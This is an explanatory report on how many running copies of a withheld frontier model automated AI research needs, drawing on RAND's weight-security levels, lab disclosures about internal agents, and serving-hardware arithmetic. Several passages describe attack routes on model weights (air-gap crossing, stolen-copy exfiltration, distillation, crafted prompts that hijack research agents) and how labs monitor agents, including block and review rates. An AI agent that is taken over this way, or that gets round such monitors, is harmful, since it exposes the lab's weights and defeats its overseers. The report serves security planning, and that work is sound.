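# Running a withheld frontier model inside the laboratory: automated AI research and the copies it requires

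## The plan to withhold the strongest model, and what counts as a copy

A company that trains a frontier AI model, meaning one that matches or beats the best of its day, can sell access to the public or keep the model on its own machines for its own staff. One reason to withhold it is that thieves have fewer ways to reach a model that the public can't use over the internet. But a company that withholds its strongest model may still want it to write code and run experiments inside the laboratory, and doing this on a large scale requires loading it onto many machines at once. Whether the company can do this and still protect the model from theft depends on how many running copies the research needs and how much each copy adds to the attack surface (all the machines, people, software and connections through which an attacker could get in).

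### What a thief gets

A model's weights are the numbers that developers adjust during training until the model does its tasks well. The largest models' weights take up terabytes of storage. Anyone with a model's weights and enough suitable chips can run it.

The usual reference on guarding model weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for RAND, a US research organisation. It concentrates on weights because nearly everything a developer has paid for ends up in them. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids the training cost but still needs the model's architecture, or internal layout, and computing power for inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the cost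 of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) at 2024 prices.

When someone abuses a chat service, their requests pass through the company's computers, where staff can read and block them, close the account and fix the gap that allowed the abuse. The company can do none of this when stolen weights run on the thief's computers. The US telecommunications agency NTIA similarly observed that when developers publish weights on purpose, users who run the model on their own or rented machines are harder to monitor than users who reach it through a service. Nobody can take back a leaked file, either. Citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral, RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

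Weights are also easier to secure than most of what a laboratory knows. An engineer can memorize an architecture and leave with it, and a later RAND report on algorithmic insights notes that such know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people. Withholding a model therefore protects the laboratory's most expensive asset but leaves the ideas behind it about as exposed as before.

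### Five levels of attacker and defence

Nevo and colleagues sort attacking operations into five classes by the people, time and money they use, and define a matching security level for each class. They also describe a sample set of defences for each level, including rules on where the weights may be kept.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Resources of one operation | Where the weights may sit |
|---|---|---|---|
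| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Mainly in ordinary cloud data centres |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | On servers only, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | In a small number of centrally managed locations |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | In physically separate setups with a hardware cap on output |
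| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | In a completely isolated network |

A system at the first four levels can "likely" stop its attackers, while the more cautious definition of SL5 requires that a defender could plausibly claim this. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5 or defend an internet-connected model against the most capable states, and that the missing measures might take about five years to develop. The top two levels also differ greatly in practice. The leading cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred standard operations a year, but they reserve billion-dollar operations for a handful of targets. A model that can do AI research could plausibly be one of those targets.

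RAND lists 38 ways an attacker could get in, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, wiretaps and armed break-in. Experts it interviewed helped score how feasible each one is for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The entry "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" bears directly on the number of copies. It scores 2 for amateurs and opportunists, 3 for crime syndicates and insiders, and 5 for both classes of state operation. Such a copy is typically a backup, a file left over from training, or a temporary duplicate that a researcher forgot to delete. In RAND's examples, which come from outside AI, thieves took a laptop on which a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee had records of 17.5 million people, and attackers got Uber's user data from backups that were less well protected than the main environment.

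The 5 suggests only that a state looking for a badly guarded duplicate at an ordinary technology company will probably find one and benefit from it. The scores represent roughly the middle of expert opinion, assume a victim with only the basic defences of SL1, and do not give a rate of theft per copy. RAND adds that such a duplicate can defeat otherwise comprehensive defences, because the attacker can bypass them.

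Among RAND's most urgent recommendations are centralising all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access, and reducing the number of people who can reach the weights. The first recommendation restricts where copies are kept, but sets no maximum number. Under SL3, a company may keep separate copies for training, research and serving customers. Employees may not make their own copies, several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new full copy, and at most 20 people may have the ability to make one. At SL4, a company may have several protected setups, each with its own copy, and a setup can be anything from a single device to a whole data centre. A plan that relies on keeping very few copies is therefore stricter about their number than RAND's advice, which would allow a company to run many copies in one well-guarded building.

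### The plan and its difficulty

If nobody can defend an internet-connected model against the strongest states, a company could keep its strongest model in a facility with no outside connection and release only smaller models whose loss it could bear. A thief who broke into the public service would then get nothing better than those smaller models.

Withholding the strongest model is already common practice, at least for a time. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, the models behind the well-known chatbots spend months in internal use before release, and some important systems may never be released. Its example is OpenAI, which launched GPT-5 while holding back for months a model with gold-medal performance at the world's leading mathematics competition. Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, also describe internal models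 as ahead of public ones, and think the industry's present security is probably insufficient against states that want to steal them. The plan also requires isolation, which is not common practice. A model that no customer may use can still run on a network that hundreds of employees reach from laptops with web browsers and email.

According to AI Frontiers, a company may also withhold a model because it speeds up research, and the company gains by using it heavily while denying it to rivals. Heavy use makes the model harder to protect. An idle model would be fairly simple to isolate, because the company could encrypt one file, put it in a guarded room and let almost nobody near it. The ability to speed up research also makes the model worth more to a thief. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) starts from this situation. It names an "AI lab approaching fully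 automated AI R&D" as a primary use case, and argues that at that stage a frontier model earns its value more from internal research than from customers. The preliminary draft, published in March 2026, is the work of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose participants include security staff from leading laboratories, and it aims to make SL5 an available option by 2028 or 2029.

The withheld model is then the one its owner most wants to keep running. An automated research workforce reads code, starts experiments, waits for results and tries again, on many projects at once. It needs to receive data and send out findings. One answer in the draft is the weight enclave, an isolated network segment that holds only the machines that must access the weights. A larger network surrounds the enclaves and is air-gapped, meaning it has no network connection to the outside.

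An air gap does not completely isolate a network. People carry storage devices across it, and RAND cites a survey of 17 malware families, found over 15 years, that used USB devices to enter air-gapped networks. One expert told RAND that automated tests on classified networks detect unintended communication with the internet about 300 times a year. The experts scored digital access across an air gap at 4 for top-priority state operations and 2 for ordinary ones.

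### Copies, replicas and agents

Talk of "thousands of copies" of a model doing research conflates quantities that can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. A copy is any complete set of the weights, whether stored on disk or loaded on chips. A replica is one group of chips with a complete copy loaded, ready to answer requests. An agent is one running session in which the model works through a task with tools, for instance by editing a program and testing it. An agent has an instruction and a history of what it has done so far, but no weights of its own, so it sends its requests to whichever replica is free.

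Many agents can share a replica. Chips generate text one token at a time, and each token requires reading weights from memory, which is slow, so operators use each pass through the weights to generate the next token for many sessions at once. Memory often limits how many sessions can share a replica, since each needs room for a working record of its text.

Take an invented model with a trillion weights at one byte each, or 1,000 gigabytes. Eight chips with 192 gigabytes apiece hold 1,536 gigabytes, so one replica fits on eight chips and leaves 536 gigabytes for sessions. If each session needs 2.5 gigabytes, there is room for 214; call it 200. In general,

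copies = stored copies + (agents at work ÷ sessions per replica, rounded up).

A thousand agents would need five replicas, on 40 chips. With a master file and one backup, the company would have seven copies. If half the agents are waiting for a test to finish and the system moves their working records elsewhere in the meantime, three replicas would be enough. If the agents instead work through very long documents and each session takes 25 gigabytes, a replica holds only 21 sessions, and the thousand agents need 48 replicas. The ratio of agents to replicas depends on the model, the chips and the work, so an outsider who doesn't know that ratio can infer little about the number of copies from the number of agents.

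Stored copies and replicas also expose the weights differently. Anyone who gains permission to read a file on disk can take the weights in it. A replica's weights are spread over several chips and disappear when the power goes off, so a thief has to get deep into the machines while they run, which is harder but still possible. In January 2024 researchers disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program read data another had left in a graphics chip's memory, and RAND notes that this data might include weights. Each new replica also needs the weights copied from storage over an internal link, which the company has to protect.

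Agents widen the attack surface even when the number of copies stays at seven. Each one takes in text and runs code, so a crafted prompt can get a model to execute an attacker's commands, an attack that RAND's experts scored at 4 for both crime syndicates and states. Each agent also sends data out, and that traffic can hide exfiltration, the removal of stolen data. The standard countermeasure is an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave a facility or network in a given time. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* points out that weights are very large files, unlike the emails or source code that defenders usually protect, and the cap takes advantage of this. At SL4, RAND suggests a hardware cap of perhaps 5 percent of the weights' size per year, at which rate a full set would take twenty years to leak. Its experts disagreed strongly over whether a company could operate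 under such a cap. Some thought it would barely disturb legitimate work, while others thought it would cripple that work and still not prevent theft.

A cap of that kind does much less against distillation, training a model on another model's outputs so that it gains some of the other's abilities. The attacker needs only a large number of answers, and text takes up little space. RAND's experts gave distillation a 3 for top-priority state operations but said they were very unsure of the figure. The exposure is much the same whether a laboratory runs one replica or fifty, since it depends on how much useful output the agents produce and who can read it.

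## What AI companies report about agents inside their own laboratories

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published measurements of the agents their own staff run. These disclosures are the most direct public evidence of how heavily a laboratory uses its models for research. They include figures for agents, hours, tasks and money, but not for copies of a model, and they lack some of the information an outsider would need to estimate the number of copies from those figures.

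### Thirty thousand agents on one platform

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed three measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*: how much of its AI research and development is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents, and how it divides its compute, or computing power. Park (2026) reports in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a summary for Korean developers, that about 30,000 agents were active at the same time on Anthropic's most heavily used internal platform in August 2026. This figure excludes any agents on other platforms.

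Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions over the same month, the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. An automatic monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000. Another monitor reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. So if an attacker took control of one of these agents, a person would almost certainly not notice until software had detected it. The block rate doesn't show how often the software would miss such an attack, and Park lists the detection rate for known misbehaviour among the things outsiders would need to check Anthropic's oversight.

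The best-known figure in the release is the 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads". To calculate it, the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude then investigated how staff do each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the AI's part in it on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no human). AI counts as leading at AL4, where it does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. In February, less than 1 percent of the work had reached AL4. By August, more than 90 percent was at AL3 (collaboration) or higher, and nothing was at AL5.

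Park mentions a check by a third party or another company's model because Claude was grading Claude here. A bigger problem for estimating the number of copies is that the index measures shares of work. It could double without any additional copies if the agents already running took over more of each task.

A figure for compute would be more useful, but three accounts of Anthropic's AI research compute in the week of July 13–20 disagree about what 12 percent measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives it as the share of all AI research compute that went to AI-driven work. IT之家 and Park report that safety research took 6 percent of all AI research compute and 12 percent of the compute used for AI-driven research. Their accounts are more detailed and agree with each other. If they are right, the 12 percent does not show how many chips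 the agents occupy.

### Agent hours and dollars

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent running time for every human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. Before June, the agents' total running time was still below the humans' working time. Since 3.1 workdays are 24.8 hours, OpenAI had on average about one agent running around the clock for each person at work. The figure covers most but not all agent use, and the human workdays are those of everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

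OpenAI also priced the agents' inference at what a customer would pay for it. The median researcher used more than $600 worth a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The median understates the average. If the top tenth use at least $7,000 each and the next four-tenths at least $600, the average is at least $940 a day even if everyone else uses nothing. A growing number of researchers run four or more agents at once at their daily peak. This count includes subagents, which other agents start, so a researcher who launches one agent may be running several.

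*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) gives a comparable ratio for the company's whole workforce. By August, its interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. This is hard to reconcile with 30,000 agents running at once. That many agents running nonstop would log about 5 million hours a week. At six to one, employees would have to work 840,000 hours a week, which would take 21,000 people working 40 hours each, and Anthropic is much smaller than that. The two figures must count different things. Many of the 30,000 may work without a person in the session and so fall outside the "interactive" hours, or 30,000 may have been active only at busy moments. Many may also have been open but idle.

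### How busy the agents are

Idle agents place little or no load on a replica. Neither company's headline figures separate the time agents spend generating text from the time they spend waiting, but Anthropic's billion decisions allow a rough estimate. Spread evenly over August, they come to about 370 a second, or one every 80 seconds per agent if the 30,000 agents made all of them. If, purely for illustration, a busy agent makes a decision every ten seconds, about 3,700 agents would have been busy at a typical moment and the other 26,000 would have been waiting. This result depends entirely on the assumed ten seconds and on what Anthropic counts as a decision, so it shows only that the number of active agents could easily be several times the number of busy ones.

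Agents seem to wait mostly for people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80 percent of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input. This is a share of the delays, not of total session time, so it doesn't show what fraction of the time agents are idle. Unlike a test run, which ends by itself, a wait for an answer may last until the user returns from lunch or until the next morning. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck because even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

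### Which model, and on which machines

A company's count of its agents can include both agents that run its strongest model and agents that run small, cheap models for routine jobs. Only the agents that run a withheld model require copies of it, and the published totals don't separate agents by model.

There is good evidence that staff widely use withheld models for ordinary research. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public announcement. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from across its research teams about the model. The median respondent reported producing around four times as much with it as without any AI, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* treats that estimate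 as somewhat too high.

OpenAI's dollar figures have a related weakness, because a model that isn't on sale has no public price. If researchers used such a model, the total either includes it at a price somebody assigned or leaves it out. OpenAI does name a model when it describes the security restrictions of summer 2026, which confined work on its Astra model to better-protected research environments. But the chip figures it gives there are for training workloads, not for the coding agents its researchers use every day.

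The published figures also do not show how many replicas serve the agents or where those replicas are. Thirty thousand agents might share one pool of chips in one building, or several pools in other companies' data centres. The agent count would be the same in both cases, even though they are very different situations for someone planning the defence.

### How far each company thinks it has got

OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, and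 high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. An automatic classifier judged whether tasks succeeded, counting only those whose outcome OpenAI could establish.

Anthropic describes a similar division of labour. By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity. Anthropic still finds Claude much weaker than people at choosing goals, and says the company has not reached recursive self-improvement, meaning an AI that designs and develops its own successor without human help.

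Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement, where Claude is weaker. The company selected 129 moments from real research sessions in which the human researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's next step was better than the human's. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. This suggests that Claude's judgement is improving, but it doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the test used only moments where the human had chosen badly.

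One Anthropic experiment indicates how much agent time a single research project takes. The company gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Each method's score was the share of a performance gap it recovered. Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent in roughly a week. The agents, which designed all their own experiments, recovered 97 percent in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

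Five agents working around the clock would log more than 800 hours in a week. A single replica could have served many times that number of agents if it held 200 sessions, as in the invented example earlier. One project like this therefore doesn't require many copies. A laboratory needs them if it wants to run hundreds of projects at once or put many more agents on each.

The number of agents working inside AI laboratories may well multiply. Every count so far comes from a period when people still had to start agents, correct them and read their work, so human attention limited how many agents a laboratory could keep busy. If agents come to need less steering, that limit will rise and the supply of chips will become the main constraint. The 2026 figures are therefore a better guide to partly automated research than to fully automated research, in which the same number of people could keep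 far more agents busy.

### What outsiders can check

The companies produced all of these numbers themselves. The closest outside look so far came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's findings that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that about 80 percent of the acceleration could tentatively be credited to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 times when models from other laboratories are included.

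For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. The report discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the material could speed up other AI developers. A replica count would show rivals how much computing power the company uses for internal research, so Anthropic would probably redact it too. The count might also help a thief by showing how many copies there are to steal. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators could perhaps learn the number without publishing it.

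Three sets of rules now cover AI developers' internal use of their models: California's SB 53, on transparency at frontier AI developers; New York's RAISE Act, on AI safety; and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A guide by Maheshwari and colleagues proposes a single report format to satisfy all three. According to the guide, the rules require developers to make and carry out plans for managing the risks of internal use, and to produce risk reports that describe their safeguards and any remaining risk.

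As the guide explains the duty, a developer could comply without stating how many copies it runs, because the duty concerns safeguards and dangers. A regulator might count the number of copies as part of the remaining risk, though. The guide would have companies write a new report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would let them focus on the most capable or riskiest one. Unlike the agent counts, such a report would be about the withheld model. The public might still learn little about the risk of theft, because the guide intends its insider-threat indicators mainly for confidential submission to regulators.

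*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes that each company log all of its computing work in a database, so that a slowdown in AI development can be verified. Such a log would come much closer to what is needed to count copies. The sample entries record the type of work, with internal inference listed separately, along with the user, the model, the type of chip and the GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). Anyone with access to the log could calculate the average number of replicas by division. If a withheld model used 19,200 GPU-hours of internal inference in a day, it occupied 800 chips on average, which makes 100 replicas at eight chips each. The sample has no column for the site, which a security reviewer would want. The public would not see the entries. The paper's examples of public disclosures show only how a company divides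 its compute, such as 66 percent for capabilities research.

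## Estimates of how many copies automated research requires

No AI company publishes a count of its replicas, so an outsider has to calculate one. The calculation is a single division:

replicas = agents generating at once ÷ sessions per replica, rounded up.

Engineers can measure how many sessions each replica can run, at least for public models, by adding agents to a rack of chips until it becomes too slow. The number of agents a fully automated laboratory would want is harder to estimate because it depends on how much extra workers add to research, and people who study that question disagree.

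### What limits the sessions on a replica

A chip works quickly only on data in its high-bandwidth memory, a small and expensive store next to the processor. Elmeleegy (2026), in the NVIDIA article *More Performance From Every Byte*, describes the model's weights and the sessions' KV caches as competing for this space. A KV cache is a session's working record, and it grows with every token the agent reads or writes. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, long agent conversations take up so much of this memory that operators have to move some caches to ordinary memory or disks. NVIDIA (2026) lists redundant copies of the weights and the caches of idle sessions among the things that fill the fast memory. An operator therefore has a commercial reason, apart from security, to serve as many sessions as possible from each copy.

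The speed the agents need also limits the number of sessions. To write the next token for every session, the chips read the weights once and each session's cache once. Each extra session therefore adds its own cache to what the chips must read, and that slows down all the others. Let W be the size of the weights, c the size of one cache, B the memory bandwidth (how much data the chips can read per second) and s the number of tokens per second each agent should get. The largest possible number of sessions is then

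n = (B ÷ s − W) ÷ c,

provided that the weights and all n caches fit in memory together.

### An illustrative laboratory

Take an invented model with 5 trillion parameters at one byte each, or 5 terabytes, running on one rack of 72 NVIDIA GB300 chips. Each chip has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, according to SemiAnalysis, so the rack has 20.7 terabytes and 15.7 are left for caches. For bandwidth, Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, lists 8 terabytes a second for NVIDIA's B200 chip. Seventy-two chips at that rate read 576 terabytes a second. Dean's own calculation works out at 25 gigabytes of cache for a session that averages 20,000 tokens. With these inputs, the speed the laboratory wants for its agents makes an enormous difference:

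| Tokens per second for each agent | Sessions per rack | Replicas for 30,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 568 | 53 |
| 60 | 184 | 164 |
| 100 | 30 | 1,000 |

The last row drops so steeply because at 100 tokens a second the chips use 87 percent of their bandwidth to read the weights, which leaves little for reading each session's cache. Real racks do not reach their full bandwidth, so the actual numbers of sessions would be lower. Speculative decoding raises them again. A small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large one checks them in a single pass, so one reading of the weights can yield several tokens.

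The middle row gives about 200 sessions per rack. At that rate, 30,000 agents, about as many as Anthropic had active on its busiest platform in August 2026, would need 150 replicas, one per rack, if they all generated text at once. The laboratory would need 600 replicas if a rack could serve only 50 sessions, and 30 if it could serve 1,000. If each rack draws about 130 kilowatts, 150 racks would draw about 20 megawatts, which a secured site might not be able to supply. Thirty racks would draw about 4 megawatts, and 600 would draw about 78.

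These figures also assume that no agent ever waits. If only about 3,700 of the 30,000 were busy at a typical moment, as in the rough estimate from Anthropic's decision counts, 19 replicas would be enough on average. The laboratory would still want more, because it needs enough replicas for the busiest hour and because agents waiting on the same cluster may all resume work at once when it becomes free.

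### Measurements on real racks

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a benchmark that measures the divisor directly. The testers replay recordings of coding agents that fixed problems in public software projects. They keep doubling the number of simulated agents until the system misses its speed target, then search for the highest number it can sustain. The requests average about 27,000 input tokens and contain up to 131,000. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, the simulated pauses for tool use last a median of about one second and at most five. These agents are therefore busy nearly all the time, as the formula requires, whereas a research agent that starts a training run may wait for hours.

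NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per chip for its GB300 rack at a target of 30 tokens a second, or 4,140 agents per rack, so eight racks would hold all 30,000. That density is four times the top of the illustrative range, and much of the difference comes from the model. The test used DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, and ran much of it at four bits per parameter, so its weights take up perhaps a sixth of the invented model's 5 terabytes. The speed target was also the slowest of three, and NVIDIA tuned the configuration itself.

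A laboratory's strongest model probably costs much more to run than DeepSeek's, and an estimate from Epoch AI gives an idea of how much more. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) multiplied the number of AI chips that the projected memory supply from 2025 to 2027 would allow by the number of agents each chip can run, counting one session that never stops as an agent. With today's most capable models, the hardware would supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent works 168 hours a week, equal to 4.2 full-time jobs, so that is 33 million to 167 million agents. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware would run about 1.9 billion agents.

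By these estimates, a chip can serve 11 to 57 times as many agents on DeepSeek's model as on a frontier model. If that ratio also holds for NVIDIA's rack, its 4,140 sessions would fall to between 73 and 363, and 30,000 agents would need roughly 80 to 410 racks. The illustrative 150 falls within that range. This check is loose because it applies an average over projected hardware to a single tuned system, and because a withheld model may be larger than any model on sale.

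The generation of chip matters even more. On NVIDIA's older H200, the same benchmark gave 1.4 agents per chip. If each eight-chip H200 server held one replica, it would serve about 11 agents, and 30,000 agents on DeepSeek's model would need nearly 2,700 replicas, compared with eight of the new racks. The gap is somewhat inflated, because Artificial Analysis set up the H200 test in-house and warns that the chip may have more room for improvement than the systems NVIDIA tuned. Still, a laboratory that gives its newest chips to training or to customers, and runs its internal agents on older ones, could need hundreds of times as many copies of its model to do the same work.

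A rack can also hold more than one replica. The GB300 results rely on disaggregation, in which some chips process the agents' input and others generate the output. Both groups need the weights, so one rack may contain two or more complete copies, and eight racks could easily hold sixteen. A single rack has space for over twenty copies of a model as small as DeepSeek's, but for at most four copies of a 5-terabyte model, and those four would leave almost no memory for caches.

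A chip's arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how many agents it can serve. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) compares chips using an Inference Performance Index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales and found that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. Elmeleegy reports that moving from NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra chips, the GB300's generation, to its Vera Rubin platform raised memory per chip by about 3 percent and agent throughput per dollar by up to 30-fold. The 30-fold figure is a vendor's maximum, and a gain per dollar is not the same as more sessions per replica. Still, a replica count based on 2026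 hardware will probably be too high for the same number of agents in 2027.

Among the serving-side inputs, hardware changes the estimated number of copies most, by a factor of more than 300 between the H200 and the GB300. The model and the speed the laboratory wants each change it by a factor of ten or more, and the share of agents that are waiting could reduce it by a factor of eight. The master file and its backups barely affect the total once there are dozens of replicas.

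### The AI 2027 forecast

The best-known forecast for an automated laboratory is about a million copies of a superhuman AI researcher, running at 50 times human thinking speed, by the end of 2027. It comes from Dean's supplement, published in April 2025, and depends on other forecasts.

Dean first projects that the world's stock of AI chips, measured in NVIDIA H100 equivalents, will grow tenfold from March 2025 to reach 100 million by December 2027. In this projection, the leading company uses 15 to 20 percent of the stock and devotes 6 percent of its share, or roughly a million H100 equivalents, to running AI researchers. Dean then converts this into 10,000 units of an inference chip that the company is assumed to design for itself, and calculates how many sessions their memory and bandwidth could support. Only the estimates of the chip supply and of who will use it are independent of the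 AI 2027 scenario. Dean calls the breakdown of the company's own compute, including the 6 percent, a best guess.

In this forecast, the number of "copies" is the number of instances, or replicas of the model, multiplied by the average number of sessions each one serves (the batch size). Dean's million copies are therefore a million agents, which share a far smaller number of sets of weights. Two extreme cases in the supplement show how much the ratio of agents to sets of weights can vary. Both use 1,000 of the imagined chips and a model whose weights take up 5 terabytes. In the first, each chip holds the whole model and serves 440 sessions, so there are 440,000 agents at 45 tokens a second each and 1,000 sets of weights. In the second, ten chips share each set of weights and serve ten sessions, so there are 1,000 agents at 1,350 tokens a second each and 100 sets of weights.

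For the last quarter of 2027, Dean expects a figure between these extremes. His quarterly table lists 600,000 agents, fewer than the million in the summary, running at 430 tokens a second. He doesn't give the number of sets of weights, but it can be estimated from the number of chips. Ten thousand chips would hold 10,000 sets at one set per chip, or 1,000 sets if each were spread across ten chips. Treating the million agents as a million copies of the weights that could be stolen would therefore overstate the number of copies by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

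The estimates of agent numbers are also well above what companies have reported so far. Dean puts the leading company at 300,000 running agents in the first quarter of 2027, ten times Anthropic's partial count from August 2026.

A laboratory also has reasons to load a withheld model besides running research agents. In Dean's breakdown for late 2027, the company spends 22 percent of its compute on generating synthetic training data, nearly four times as much as on its AI researchers. Generating data requires running a model, and if the strongest model does it, most of the copies could be writing training material instead of doing research. Dean guesses that in 2024 OpenAI generated some of its synthetic data with its unreleased Orion model and far more with the smaller GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning, where a model practises on tasks and learns from its successes, also requires running the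 model, so training clusters hold copies that a count of agents would not include. Monitoring takes another 4 percent of compute, but Dean assigns it to a model about ten times cheaper to run, so it would add few copies of the strongest one.

### How many agents are worth running

Dean could have given the agents more than 6 percent of the company's compute, since chips that run experiments could run agents instead. Dean stops there because more agents would leave too little compute for their experiments, which get 35 percent by late 2027. With chips equivalent to 15 million H100s and 600,000 agents, each agent uses 1.5 H100s to run and has nearly nine more for its experiments. If the company doubled the number of agents and took the chips from the experiment budget, each would have fewer than four for experiments. Researchers can judge many machine learning ideas only by training a model,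 so beyond some point adding agents mostly makes them wait longer for compute.

*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) reports that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. Naam reads this as steeply diminishing returns to AI activity. The figures would look much the same if the agents were very useful but the company had no spare chips for more experiments, or if the agents spent most of their tokens on improving each experiment. In all three cases, the number of experiments has grown far more slowly than the amount of AI labour.

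Naam also distinguishes speed from ability. Adding agents can solve many problems faster, but on harder problems the gains often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. Naam therefore doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would keep producing breakthroughs on the hardest problems. The distinction matters less for the number of copies a laboratory runs than for superintelligence, because a company in a race will pay for speed. It may run hundreds of copies to finish in a week what would otherwise take a month, even if the result would be the same.

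In a report for Epoch AI, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives a more formal version of the doubt. A second factory doubles output, but a second research team adds no new discovery if it makes the same one as the first. More researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks, have them done at the same time and combine the results. Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology", and Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents is one example. In Trammell's model, whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology, limits effective research effort.

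A laboratory can use only a limited number of agents productively at any given moment. One reason is that some steps must happen in order. Computations in a training run depend on earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs in parallel but don't shorten any single run. The other reason is coordination, because a million researchers need a million plans that don't duplicate each other, and they have to learn from each other's results. Standard growth models omit this limit. They allow for diminishing returns, but assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are.

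Trammell distinguishes three cases for what happens after automation. If the technology for working in parallel improves at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, the standard prediction of explosive progress still holds. If it improves more slowly but still faster than technology in general, the explosion happens later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, progress speeds up once but doesn't keep accelerating. A laboratory in the third case would have little use for the hundreds of thousands of agents in Dean's forecast.

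Trammell gives several good reasons to think the ceiling is higher for AI than for people. New agents can start with the same weights and context as their colleagues. They can share code and experiment logs without years of training, and presumably they will not leave to found a competitor. This could produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. But today's agents think too much alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to train more variety into their models. Until then, when a laboratory runs many sessions of the same model, later sessions are likely to repeat some of what earlier ones have tried.

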